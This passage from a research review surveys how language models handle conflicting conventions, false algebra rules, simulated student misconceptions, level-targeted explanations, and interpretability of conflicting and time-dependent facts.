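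Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a related pattern in long factual answers. A false claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest model tested and 1.71 times as likely in an 8-billion-weight model, although the larger model made fewer mistakes overall. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong choices would repeat a mistake a third of the time if the conversation contained one of them, and more often if it contained several. The models also became more confident after seeing an earlier answer, even an incorrect one.

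All three studies concern errors, but the formula predicts the same behavior for conventions. If the first line of a solution clearly reveals a convention, the model should use it for the rest of the solution, but if that line fits either convention, the model could still switch later.

### Training on right and wrong mathematics

The formula assumes that how well a model learns a convention depends only on the convention's frequency. Training may instead favor the correct answer when texts disagree. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. The paper's November 2026 revision covers models from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion weights.

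The main training collection contains 5,000 problems, such as expanding brackets, and each appears equally often with a correct and an incorrect solution. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the "random" version of the collection, the incorrect solution contains an arbitrary slip and might end in 2x + 11. In the "coherent" version, the incorrect solutions to all problems of the same type follow the same false rule. For brackets the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

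The obvious test is to check whether a model finds the correct answer more probable than an incorrect one, but this test is biased. Suppose a model has no preference and simply copies the training frequencies. If slips can produce ten different wrong answers, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer then wins every comparison by ten to one. Krestnikov's "share" measure avoids this by adding up the wrong answers:

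share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)],

where the sum covers every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced for that problem. The model that copies frequencies now gets 50/(50 + 50), or exactly 50%, however many wrong answers there are. A share above 50% therefore indicates a preference for the correct answer.

With random errors, the 86M model's share was 59.0%. It was 59.4% with a second collection, in which each problem appears only once. The biased tests made the preference look three to four times as large. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the wrong answer used in training, the correct answer received 77.6% of the probability and was the more probable of the two in 87.4% of pairs.

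The smaller models showed no preference on the main collection, where their shares ranged from 18.6% to 44.1%. They had not learned the mathematics well enough for the measure to work. In a related check, a 3.5M-parameter model trained only on correct solutions had a share of 64% instead of the expected 100%. On the second collection, models with 12M or more parameters showed a preference.

When the false rule was coherent, the models learned the false algebra about as well as the true algebra, and their preference for true answers disappeared. The shares for true answers were between 43.5% and 48.8% on the main collection. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to length, because the false answers were slightly shorter and shorter answers tend to receive more probability. On the second collection, where the answers were of equal length, the shares were 49.3% to 49.9%.

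To find out what separates random errors from a coherent rule, Krestnikov varied the method of choosing wrong answers for the training text. In one version, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the correct answer plus an offset from a fixed list of ten, chosen by the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. If the offset for 2 were +6, for example, the wrong answer to 12 × 7 would be 90. A model can learn this rule. In another version, the choice of offset depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned the rule. The table gives the shares for larger models, with answers of equal length and problems that the models had not seen in training.

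| How the text picks the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By a selector that no model learned | 56.1% | 54.8% | – | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By a selector that models can learn | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The models in the bottom row may have shifted towards the false system, or they may have been less sure of the correct answer because they had learned the arithmetic less well. The two training collections did not contain the same problems, so the models may have learned multiplication better from one than from the other. Krestnikov had deleted the weights and kept only ratios of probabilities, which cannot show which explanation is correct.

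Another measurement counts against a simple shift. At 474M, the correct answer received about 64% of the probability shared between it and the wrong answer that the selector picked. The correct answer's share of the total was 43.4%, so the selected wrong answer received roughly 24%, and about a third went to wrong answers that the rule would never have given for that problem. A model that had fully learned the selector would have given those other answers almost no probability.

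### How much does frequency matter?

When a false rule is coherent, its frequency in the training text strongly affects which answer the model favors. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model gave the false answer a higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, it favored the false answer in 90% of pairs. A model that copied frequencies exactly would favor the false answer in every pair in both cases, so these percentages reflect the model's imprecision as well as its training text.

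Scattered errors are less harmful, even when they are in the majority. Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and up to four different incorrect ones. With two incorrect solutions, the 86M model gave the correct one 44.9% of the probability, compared with its frequency of 33.3%. With four, the model gave it 36.1%, compared with a frequency of 20%. The correct solution got more probability than its frequency alone would explain, but less than half.

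The first version of the paper made stronger claims, and Krestnikov has withdrawn three of them. The first was that a model's preference for the truth grows steadily as the false system becomes longer to describe, which would follow if models favored whatever is easiest to compress. Adding more false rules did make the correct answer win more pairwise comparisons, but only because each wrong answer received a smaller part of the probability. In the smallest model, the correct answer's share fell from 47.9% with one false rule to 38.7% with ten. The second claim was that models actively favor coherent errors over the truth, but this turned out to be an effect of answer length. The third was that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors. Compression is still in the paper's title, but as a motivation for the work, not a mechanism that it measured.

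When a differently constructed collection contained a single false rule, the correct answer got 55.6% at 86M. Some consistent rules therefore do fare worse, and Krestnikov does not know which property determines whether they do.

### From false rules to valid conventions

None of these experiments used two legitimate conventions, so the claim that models would keep both is an inference, though a fairly natural one. A sign convention resembles the coherent false rule in the way that seems to matter, because anyone who knows the convention can predict the sign. If training does not filter out a consistent false rule, it should be even less likely to filter out a valid one. A different experiment, in *Where Knowledge Collides*, also supports this inference. GPT-2 XL ended up assigning probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 to two equally frequent contradictory facts.

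Cross-checking may also expose false rules without ruling out valid conventions. When Krestnikov added steps in which solutions had to agree with a calculation from another area of mathematics, the 3.5M model favored the correct answer in 71% of pairs, compared with 47% without these steps. The size of the effect is uncertain because this experiment used only the pairwise test. But false algebraic rules eventually contradict other mathematics, while both forms of the first law fit every measurement of a gas, so more text about gases would not show either convention to be wrong.

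But a share of 50% would not show how a model represents the two conventions. The model might give each sign half of the probability on every problem, or it might be certain of plus on half of the problems and certain of minus on the rest. Bao and Redish faced the same difficulty with school classes that had identical average scores. The mixture formula predicts that a model given good cues will be nearly certain on most problems. Krestnikov's problems deliberately contained no cues about which system a solution would follow, so they cannot test this prediction.

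The convention a model uses can also depend on how many notations each convention has. According to *What Should a Large Language Model See?* (2026), models that propose physical equations write the same Laplacian, a sum of second derivatives, in three ways: as d2u/dx2 + d2u/dy2, as ∇²u or as Δu. The study converts them all to one form before scoring. Suppose that 60% of texts follow one convention, split equally among three notations, and 40% follow another convention that has only one notation. The most probable notation is then the minority convention's, at 40% against 20% for each of the others. A system that always outputs its most probable answer could therefore use the rarer convention, even if the model had learned the frequencies perfectly.

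### Do the source and style of a text matter?

Krestnikov's correct and incorrect solutions looked alike. On the web, a chemistry department's lecture notes look different from a forum post, and a model might learn more from one than from the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that this can happen in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about them. The training text also included definitions of the aliases, such as one linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers to the questions and the other only for definitions that didn't.

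In a second round of training, the model received only definitions of new aliases, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them. It later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It grew with model size, first became noticeable at about 1 billion weights, and appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. In one test, the model absorbed definitions with a tag it had never seen before better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. They used only artificial data and left open whether ordinary training text has the same effect.

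Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, looked for preferences that models already have from their original training. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies with conflicting facts, each set in its own style. After training LLaMA-2-7B on both, they checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability. The newspaper-style version beat the novel-style version 63.9% of the time and the social-media-style version 60.7% of the time. Newspapers and scientific reports were about equal. Correctly spelled versions beat poorly spelled ones 59.5% of the time. The preference for newspaper style held even when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel.

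Li and colleagues think the model had learned to treat formal style as evidence that a text agrees with most other texts. They supported this by changing which style agreed with the majority. The preference disappeared when additional texts backed the newspaper and novel versions equally often, and it reversed when they backed the novels nine times out of ten. This is worrying for a minority convention, because a model might learn less from chemistry texts if their signs disagree with most of what it has seen. But the test sentences didn't indicate which source to follow. A question that mentions chemistry does, and the mixture formula then favors the chemists' sign however rare it is overall.

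Later work found weaker effects of credibility. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Changing how credible the people and institutions in these documents seemed had little effect on how firmly the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened adoption somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) studied claims in prompts instead of training text. How much models changed their answers had almost no correlation with the source's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07).

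When two conventions are both valid, a source is useful because it predicts which sign the text will use, not because it is more reliable. The chemistry textbook and the physics textbook are equally trustworthy. Models seem able to learn from this kind of information. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed each document's web address in front of it during training, and models then needed less text to reach the same performance. The study suggests that the addresses help by grouping documents by source or topic. The model may learn to give more weight to useful groups, or it may just organize what it learns better, without learning which groups are good.

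A label has to be specific to work well. Full addresses and site names such as en.wikipedia.org worked about equally well, but endings such as ".org" worked much worse. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models given web addresses or detailed quality scores needed 60 billion pieces of text to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while coarse labels in front of the text made no noticeable difference. Neither study examined conventions, but the first law suggests why detail would matter for them too. An address that names the physics or chemistry department indicates the likely sign of W, but the ending ".edu" fits both departments.

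## Can a model keep a simplified and an advanced account apart?

Next-word prediction rewards a model for learning two conventions and the cues that show which one applies. A model that has learned both may still use the wrong one, as students do when they know that the Bohr atom is inaccurate but begin with it anyway.

The most direct experiments on this question use misconceptions, such as a false rule of algebra. Unlike a simplified account, which is useful within limits, a misconception is simply wrong. But a model that imitates a student has to apply the false rule only to certain problems, much as a chemistry student has to use the Bohr model of the atom only for problems where it works.

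### Training a model to make one mistake

Trainee teachers can practice on simulated students, and a realistic simulated student should make particular mistakes while solving other problems correctly. In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to create such students by training a model on algebra.

In the equation 5x = 2(x + 6), the 2 multiplies both terms in the brackets, so the next line is 5x = 2x + 12, and x = 4. A common mistake is to multiply only the first term, which gives 5x = 2x + 6 and x = 2. Krestnikov used the same false rule for brackets. A student who makes this mistake can usually still solve 3x = 12, which has no brackets.

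The team wrote software that generates 16 types of linear equations, with line-by-line solutions that are either correct or contain a mistake known from studies of secondary-school students. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on 2,000 correct solutions for each type, until it solved at least 90% of the problems. Then they trained copies of this model on 100 to 3,200 solutions that all contained the same mistake. They counted a copy as successful if it reproduced the mistake in at least 90% of the problems where that mistake can occur and solved at least 90% of the others correctly.

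The copies learned most of the mistakes easily, but they also became less accurate on unrelated problems. One mistake, multiplying only the first term, is possible in just two of the equation types. After training on 3,200 examples of it, the model solved 4.3% of those equations correctly, and its accuracy on all the other types fell to 49.7%. (The paper's text and its list of definitions label this mistake differently, and these figures use the list's label.) Another mistake is to read 2(x + 6) as 2 + (x + 6). As the number of training examples of this mistake rose from 100 to 3,200, accuracy on the equations it should not affect fell from 64.1% to 19.8%.

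This is to be expected given the prediction loss. Every solution in the second round of training contained the mistake, so nothing in that round rewarded the model for solving an equation correctly.

Adding correct solutions restored most of the lost accuracy. The model that had learned to add instead of multiply rose from 23% to 87% overall accuracy with one correct solution for every four mistaken ones, and to 91% with equal numbers of each. It still reproduced the mistake more than 90% of the time where it was supposed to.

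Those last two figures are hard to reconcile unless the model could give both answers. Adding instead of multiplying is possible in four of the 16 types, so a model that always made this mistake when it could would score at most 75% overall. A score of 91% implies that the model could also solve most of those equations correctly, presumably when the prompt asked for a correct solution.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the same Llama model and two smaller ones, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B. They again found that a ratio of one to four could be enough. Neither study presents this ratio as a general threshold, and the results differed for a few mistakes. The model in the 2024 study reproduced one of them only 9% of the time after 3,200 examples, yet its overall accuracy still fell to 19%.

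### Ten mistakes at once

Liu and colleagues trained each of their three models on ten mistakes together, with 100 to 800 solutions for each mistake and no extra correct solutions. As the number of examples grew, the models got better at reproducing the mistakes, and their overall accuracy rose from 93% to 98%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of mistake helps a model distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. The prompt may also have played a part. Four of the ten mistakes affect the same last step, in which 3x = 12 should become x = 4:

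| Mistake in the last step | Result for 3x = 12 |
|---|---|
| Add the two numbers | x = 15 |
| Leave out the division | x = 12 |
| Subtract the second number from the first | x = −9 |
| Divide the wrong way round | x = 1/4 |

A model trained on ten mistakes can produce each one on request only if it uses the prompt to determine which to make. A model trained on a single mistake can ignore the request and make that mistake every time. Training on ten mistakes may have worked better because it forced the models to rely on a cue in the prompt. Two sign conventions for the same equation would force a model to do the same. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but removing the part of the prompt that identifies the mistake would be a simple check.

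The models needed a lot of data. With 80 solutions for each mistake, they reached 90% on only one of the ten mistakes. They also needed worked solutions. When the training text gave only final answers, they reproduced the mistakes less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples of a single mistake.

A final answer often doesn't show which mistake produced it. For 5x = 2(x + 6), multiplying only the x by 2 gives x = 2, and so does adding the 2 instead of multiplying by it. Similarly, in problems on the first law of thermodynamics, only the working shows which sign convention the writer used.

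### Playing a student from a prompt

Developers often create a simulated student just by describing the role in a prompt. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether a model in this role keeps its misconception until a teacher addresses it. One of their examples is a student who calculates 182 − 125 as 63 instead of 57 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

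The model received the problem and the student's wrong answer, followed by one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the actual misconception, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. If F is the share of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer, the score is

F(targeted) − ½ [F(misaligned) + F(generic)].

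A student who changes their mind only after targeted feedback would score 1, and one who responds equally to all feedback would score 0. The team tested seven open models with 4 to 120 billion weights. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B switched to the correct answer after 91% of targeted, 89% of misaligned and 73% of generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. Qwen3-4B switched 92% to 94% of the time after each type, for a score of 0.01.

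The models behaved as if any correction meant they should drop the role and solve the problem. This may be partly due to the test, which gave them a student's wrong answer but not the misconception that produced it. An answer such as x = 2 doesn't by itself establish which mistake the model should defend. The score is also based on the assumption that real students keep a wrong answer when the feedback is irrelevant, though some would surely try again after being told they were wrong. Further training on examples of the desired behavior raised the score by up to 0.56, so the low scores do not reflect a fixed limit.

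### A model with only primary-school text

Most models learn simple and advanced accounts from the same mass of web text. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, removed the advanced ones. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tried to keep only material that American children meet by the end of fifth grade, at about age 11. The filter had four stages:

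1. It discarded pages on which more than 5% of the words are ones that people typically learn after age 12.
2. A commercial model graded a sample of pages by school level, and the team trained two classifiers on those grades to sort the rest.
3. Fixed rules removed pages with advanced notation, such as exponents, roots and algebraic equations.
4. The final selection avoided pages with terms that are much more common in material for higher grades.

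About 88 billion pieces of text remained. To check the filter, the team ran it on 6,000 passages written for older students. It kept 2.5% of them, and only three of the passages it kept clearly contained concepts that were too advanced. Because it was so strict, the filter also rejected about 65% of passages from a set of genuine primary-school texts.

The team trained LittleLearner, a model with 5 billion weights, on the filtered text and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text. The table paraphrases some of the two models' answers.

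| Question | LittleLearner | Model trained on unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|
| What is gravity? | the force that pulls everything down | a force between any two objects that weakens with the square of their distance |
| What is a magnet? | a piece of metal made to attract other metal | a material with a property called magnetism |
| What is Schrödinger's cat? | a cat with two faces | a thought experiment in quantum mechanics |
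| What does E = mc² mean? | a mathematical constant, and a *Star Wars* character | energy is equivalent to mass times the speed of light squared |

LittleLearner's answer about gravity is a reasonable simplified account for someone standing on the ground, although it does not explain why the Moon orbits the Earth. The answers about the cat and the equation are false, and the model gave them without any sign of doubt. It had learned simplified accounts but not where they stop being useful, which there was little reason to mention in its training text. The other model had presumably been trained on many simple descriptions of gravity too, but it gave the advanced one when the question did not indicate a level.

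Teaching LittleLearner through the prompt did not help much. Three worked examples raised its accuracy on primary-school mathematics problems from 34.0% to 36.8% and left its accuracy on more advanced problems at about 6%. Written explanations of the method had no effect. Li, Zeller and colleagues note that larger models may learn better from prompts.

They also warn against treating LittleLearner as a simulated child. For example, it was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, which schools teach first.

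### Asking for a simpler explanation

People who use ordinary models can ask for a particular level, such as an explanation for a five-year-old. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, tested how well this works on 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall. They asked GPT-4 (the June 2023 version, last accessed in August 2024) to answer each question for someone with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education.

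For each of 400 questions, three people who did not know the intended level read an explanation and judged which of three levels it suited. The majority judgment matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers also collected explanations from web pages aimed at each level for 40 questions, and judgments of these matched 79% of the time.

Readers judged most of GPT-4's explanations to be at high-school level, whatever level the prompt specified. They judged some explanations intended for graduate readers to be elementary, and vice versa. Explanations that seemed simpler than intended tended to answer questions similar to those on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Joshi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 associated such questions with simple answers. If so, the topic of the question partly overrode the level stated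 in the prompt.

In a second study, people judged whether explanations told them something new that they could connect to what they already knew. For participants with graduate degrees in physics, an explanation written for their level met this standard on only 19% of the questions. So GPT-4 had trouble writing advanced explanations as well as simple ones.

Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed (2025), in *EDUADAPT*, found that all nine models they tested scored lowest when answering science questions for grades 1–2 and highest for grades 9–12. They used models to write and filter about 48,000 questions with answers for grades 1 to 12. The nine tested were open models from 2024 and early 2025 with 1.5 to 24 billion weights. Each prompt stated the grade, and three other models scored the answers out of 10 against reference answers. The table shows the results for the largest model tested, Mistral-Small-24B.

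| Grades | Written answers (out of 10) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6.22 | 86.2% |
| 3–5 | 7.09 | 85.8% |
| 6–8 | 7.70 | 80.5% |
| 9–12 | 8.38 | 86.3% |

The multiple-choice results suggest that this model had learned the early material about as well as the advanced material, so its lower written scores probably had another cause. Naeem and colleagues read a sample of its answers for the youngest students and found suitably simple language, but also invented facts and digressions. Part of the gap may also come from the test itself. Human reviewers gave the questions and reference answers for grades 1–2 an average of 7.7 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for grades 9–12, and a good answer can lose points when the reference is poor.

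Neither study directly tested whether a model switches between accounts. An explanation of the Bohr atom could be wrongly rated as advanced because its sentences are long, and one of quantum mechanics could be wrongly rated as simple because its sentences are short.

Word definitions test content more clearly, because researchers can count the meanings in an answer. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define 164 English words with several meanings, such as "bat". The researchers treated a definition as complete if it gave every meaning, mentioned that there were others, or asked which one the user wanted. The models were DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024 or 2025.

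| Request | Complete definitions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| What is the definition of the word? | 69% to 84% |
| The same, "in simple language" | 22% to 44% |
| Explain it "like I am 5 years old" | 1% to 16% |

The models could still produce the missing meanings. When the researchers added a reminder that some words have more than one meaning, Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete definitions rose by 51 percentage points for the five-year-old and 39 points for simple language. A single familiar meaning may be the best answer for a small child, but an adult learning English who asks for simple language and gets only one meaning could reasonably conclude that "bat" means only the animal. Ellinger and colleagues also used 116 pairs of answers to train Llama 3.1 8B to prefer complete definitions. Its share of complete definitions in simple language rose by 26 points on words that were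 not in the training data.

### How do models compare with students?

The reminder worked much like the interviewer's question that led most of Baily and Finkelstein's students to improve on their description of the electron as planet-like. In both cases, the first answer was a poor indication of what else the student or model could say.

A model has no direct equivalent of the students' delay on statements that conflict with intuition, because it does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word whether the question is easy or hard. A researcher could instead measure how much reasoning the model writes before it answers, how much more probable the correct answer is than the intuitive one, or how many layers it takes for the correct answer to become the more probable of the two. None of the experiments described here did this with matched statements like Shtulman and Valcarcel's.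 The algebra studies measured only accuracy, and a lesson can improve students' accuracy without removing the delay. The recovery from 23% to 87% therefore does not show whether the false rule still competes with the correct one each time the model solves an equation.

Studies have also largely not measured whether models merge the two accounts, as some students do when they describe an electron as a particle and a wave at once. The algebra studies counted correct answers and answers with the intended mistake, so an answer that blended the two would have counted as neither. LittleLearner had no quantum account to merge, and its two-faced cat looks like a blend of an unfamiliar name and familiar ideas. The first law of thermodynamics would make a better test, because mixing its two sign conventions produces a recognizable wrong answer.

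There is more evidence about recognizing when each account applies. Models can rely on vocabulary, much as the engineering students did when a question about forces moved from the laboratory to an elevator. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared people and models on similar material, though it studied trust in speakers rather than accounts of physics. Adults in 24 countries trusted a scientist more than a spiritual leader on obscure New Age statements. Models favored the spiritual leader and turned to the scientist only when the statements used the vocabulary of physics. The models separated religious from scientific subjects more sharply than people did. This helps when the wording reliably indicates the subject, but it could mislead a model when someone asks an advanced question in everyday words.

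In a second experiment, models role-playing particular participants accurately reproduced their initial confidence in religious and scientific beliefs. But when a trusted expert called the mechanism behind a belief a mystery, the participants became less confident in their religious beliefs, and the models did not reproduce this drop. Similarly, Do and colleagues' simulated students could start from a student's wrong answer but did not respond to teaching as the researchers expected a student to. Matching people's initial responses is therefore weak evidence that a model holds two accounts as people do.

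For a closer comparison, researchers could teach a model the simplified account first and the advanced one later, as schools do. Li, Zeller and colleagues propose a similar experiment for LittleLearner, in which they would introduce negative numbers or algebraic notation after its primary-school training and measure how the old and new knowledge interfere. They have not yet run it, so there are no results to compare with children's.

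## Where are rival answers stored, and how does a cue select one?

Researchers can rarely tell from a model's answers whether it stores two accounts separately or blends them, so some look inside the model. Most of them study simple facts, such as a person's university or a footballer's club, because each has a short answer that is easy to pick out among the possible next words.

### Two answers and no cue

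*Where Knowledge Collides* created contradictions that no cue could settle. The researchers invented 2,000 people and wrote short Wikipedia-style biographies of them. Half of the people had one biography, and the other half had two that were identical except for the university or employer named. The names of these institutions were made up, so no model could have learned about them before.

The team then trained four small open models further on the biographies. Each model had a clean twin, which received the same training without the second biographies. The conflicted model therefore learned two answers to the prompt "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", while its twin learned only one.

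The team used the logit lens to see what each version of GPT-2 XL would predict if it stopped at a given layer. They measured the entropy of each prediction, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more words. The two versions became more certain at the same pace through the middle layers and diverged only at about layer 40 of 48. From there the twin's entropy kept falling towards zero, while the conflicted model's rose again as a competing answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern.

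This shows where the competition becomes visible in the prediction, but the weights may store the answers elsewhere. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, which could carry information about both universities in a form the lens does not turn into words.

Patching tests whether the late layers affect the answer. The team took cases in which the conflicted model gave the second biography's answer and replaced some of that model's attention output with the twin's, which reflects only the first biography. They repeated this for real people and events, using facts Augenstein's group had collected and adding an altered version of 1,000 of them to the training text. The table gives the share of answers that switched.

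| Model | Best single layer, invented | Best single layer, real | 30 chosen heads, invented | 30 chosen heads, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The best single layer was always among the last few. Patching 30 heads chosen from several layers had much more effect than patching a similar number from one layer, which has 25 to 32 heads in these models. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, the most of the four models, and patching a larger share of them brought its results close to Llama's.

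Real facts were harder to switch than invented ones in every model. The real names and answers had already appeared in the models' original training data, and more of the heads contributed strongly to both answers. After the team discarded those shared heads, an average of 13.9 of OPT's 30 heads remained for invented people and 7.1 for real facts. Multiplying the remaining heads' output by five to favor the wanted answer switched at least 97% of the invented answers in all four models and 56% to 87% of the real ones.

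The team also looked for heads that settle conflicts in general. They selected heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts, which gave 5 heads in GPT-2 XL and up to 27 in the other models. Patching these switched between 5% and 52% of the invented answers and between 3% and 29% of the real ones. The team concluded that a dedicated mechanism for conflicts is unlikely. They suggest that separate circuits (sets of connected components) retrieve the two answers, and that the model gives the one with the stronger signal.

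That conclusion is plausible but tentative. In Qwen3-4B, 24 shared heads switched 52% of the invented answers, which is a lot if these heads have no general role. The search would also miss a shared circuit whose members each contribute only a little. The team patched only attention heads, not the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that transform every word's activation separately and that earlier research links to stored facts. Heads that favor the prompt or stored knowledge are also hard to identify. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarizes earlier work reporting that these heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

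### Components that respond to dates

The question "Who was president of South Korea?" has several right answers, and a year selects one of them. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the parts of a model that use the year. They treated the model as a network of heads and MLPs and scored each connection e by how much its removal reduces the probability of the right answer for year T:

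S(e, T) = log p(answer | question, T) − log p(answer | question, T, without e).

Connections with a high score form the circuit for that question. The team built circuits for the years 1999, 2004 and 2009, with questions about presidents, chief executives and footballers' clubs, among others. They also built circuits for timeless facts, such as the color of the inside of a fruit. In Llama-2-7B, two heads appeared in almost all of the dated circuits and in none of the timeless ones. Park and colleagues named them temporal heads and found similar ones in two other models. They then switched these heads off:

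| Model | Heads switched off | Dated facts | Timeless facts | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The first two pairs of scores are average probabilities in percent, and the last pair measures overlap with the reference answers. Turning off the temporal heads affected almost only dated facts, and the models still kept 73% to 88% of their score on those, so other components must also use the date. Park and colleagues found several "backup" heads that appeared in many, but not all, of the circuits for dated facts. With the temporal heads off, Llama-2 more often named a president from the wrong year, especially around a change of president.

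These heads do more than detect numbers. They played no part in facts about Roman numerals, but they did contribute, less strongly, when the prompt replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". In another test, the team recorded a head's output on prompts the model answered correctly for a certain year and added it to a prompt the model got wrong. In one case this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president at the time. One of the two temporal heads corrected more answers this way than any other head in Llama-2.

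*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) examined the MLPs instead, using transcoders, which are wider copies of a model's MLPs that reproduce the same output with only a few units active at once. Each unit, or feature, tends to have a recognizable meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features responded to every year from 2020 to 2024, and about 40 more responded to each particular year. Some of these year-specific features concerned events, including one for the coronavirus pandemic. The general features were in layers 4 to 7, as were many of the year-specific ones, so the model does not seem to detect that a year is present before detecting which year it is.

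For questions about 2020, reversing the 31 general features reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the expected ones from 0.91 to 0.38, while reversing 31 random features reduced it only to 0.74. Reversing the general features also made answers from other years more probable. When a question asked about the most recent case, amplifying the features for 2020 raised the score only from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 when the year was stated. The question's wording still pointed to the present, which may explain part of the shortfall. The general features are therefore necessary for using a date, but amplifying the features for a year is not enough to make the model answer as of that year. In Qwen3-4B, reversing the general features also changed results on mathematics and common sense considerably, so the features found there may not be specific to time.

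When Govindan and colleagues applied the temporal-heads method to Gemma 2 2B, it found heads only in layers 0, 2 and 7, whereas the transcoders also revealed influential features in layer 14. A list of "time components" therefore depends partly on which components a method can detect.

### One question, two routes

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) follows the year from the prompt to the answer, which neither study above does. It uses prompts such as "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is Juventus for 2020 and Real Madrid for 2010. The paper tests four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, it keeps only questions the model answered correctly for at least two years that have different answers, so the model had already learned both answers and could select between them.

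In a language model of this kind, each word's activation can draw only on the words before it. Information about the year could reach the final word, "for", where the model predicts the answer, either directly or through Ronaldo's name or "played". Niwa and colleagues blocked each path separately, across nine neighboring layers at a time. Blocking the path from the year to the name in the early and middle layers made the right answer less probable, as did blocking the path from the year to "for" from the middle layers onwards. Blocking the path from the year to "played" had little effect.

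To test how the year affects the model's processing of Ronaldo's name, researchers ran the same prompt with 2010 and with 2020, and copied the activation at the end of the name from the 2020 run into the 2010 run. Across such pairs, this strengthened the answer for the copied year, weakened the answer for the original year, and hardly changed the answers for other years. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

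The copied activation might contain only a general label meaning "2020". To check, the researchers averaged the difference between the two years over other people and organisations and added that average to the 2010 activation instead. They measured the result by the recovery

R = (D_after − D_2010) / (D_2020 − D_2010),

where D is the model's score for Juventus minus its score for Real Madrid. If D were −4 in the 2010 run and +4 in the 2020 run, an intervention that raised it from −4 to −0.5 would have a recovery of 3.5/8, or 0.44. (These scores are invented.) With the year blocked everywhere else, the true activation had a recovery of 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the model. The average difference had at most 0.10. The year therefore changes the representation of Ronaldo in a way that is mostly specific to Ronaldo.

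The words "played for" then influence which attention heads carry information from the name to the end of the prompt. Niwa and colleagues found the 10% of heads whose attention to the name changed most when they changed the relation, for example from "played for" to "was attending". Removing the information these heads carried from the name changed the model's top prediction in 52% to 67% of prompts. Doing the same to comparable random heads changed it in 8% to 12% of prompts, and to heads sensitive to the year in 2% to 5%.

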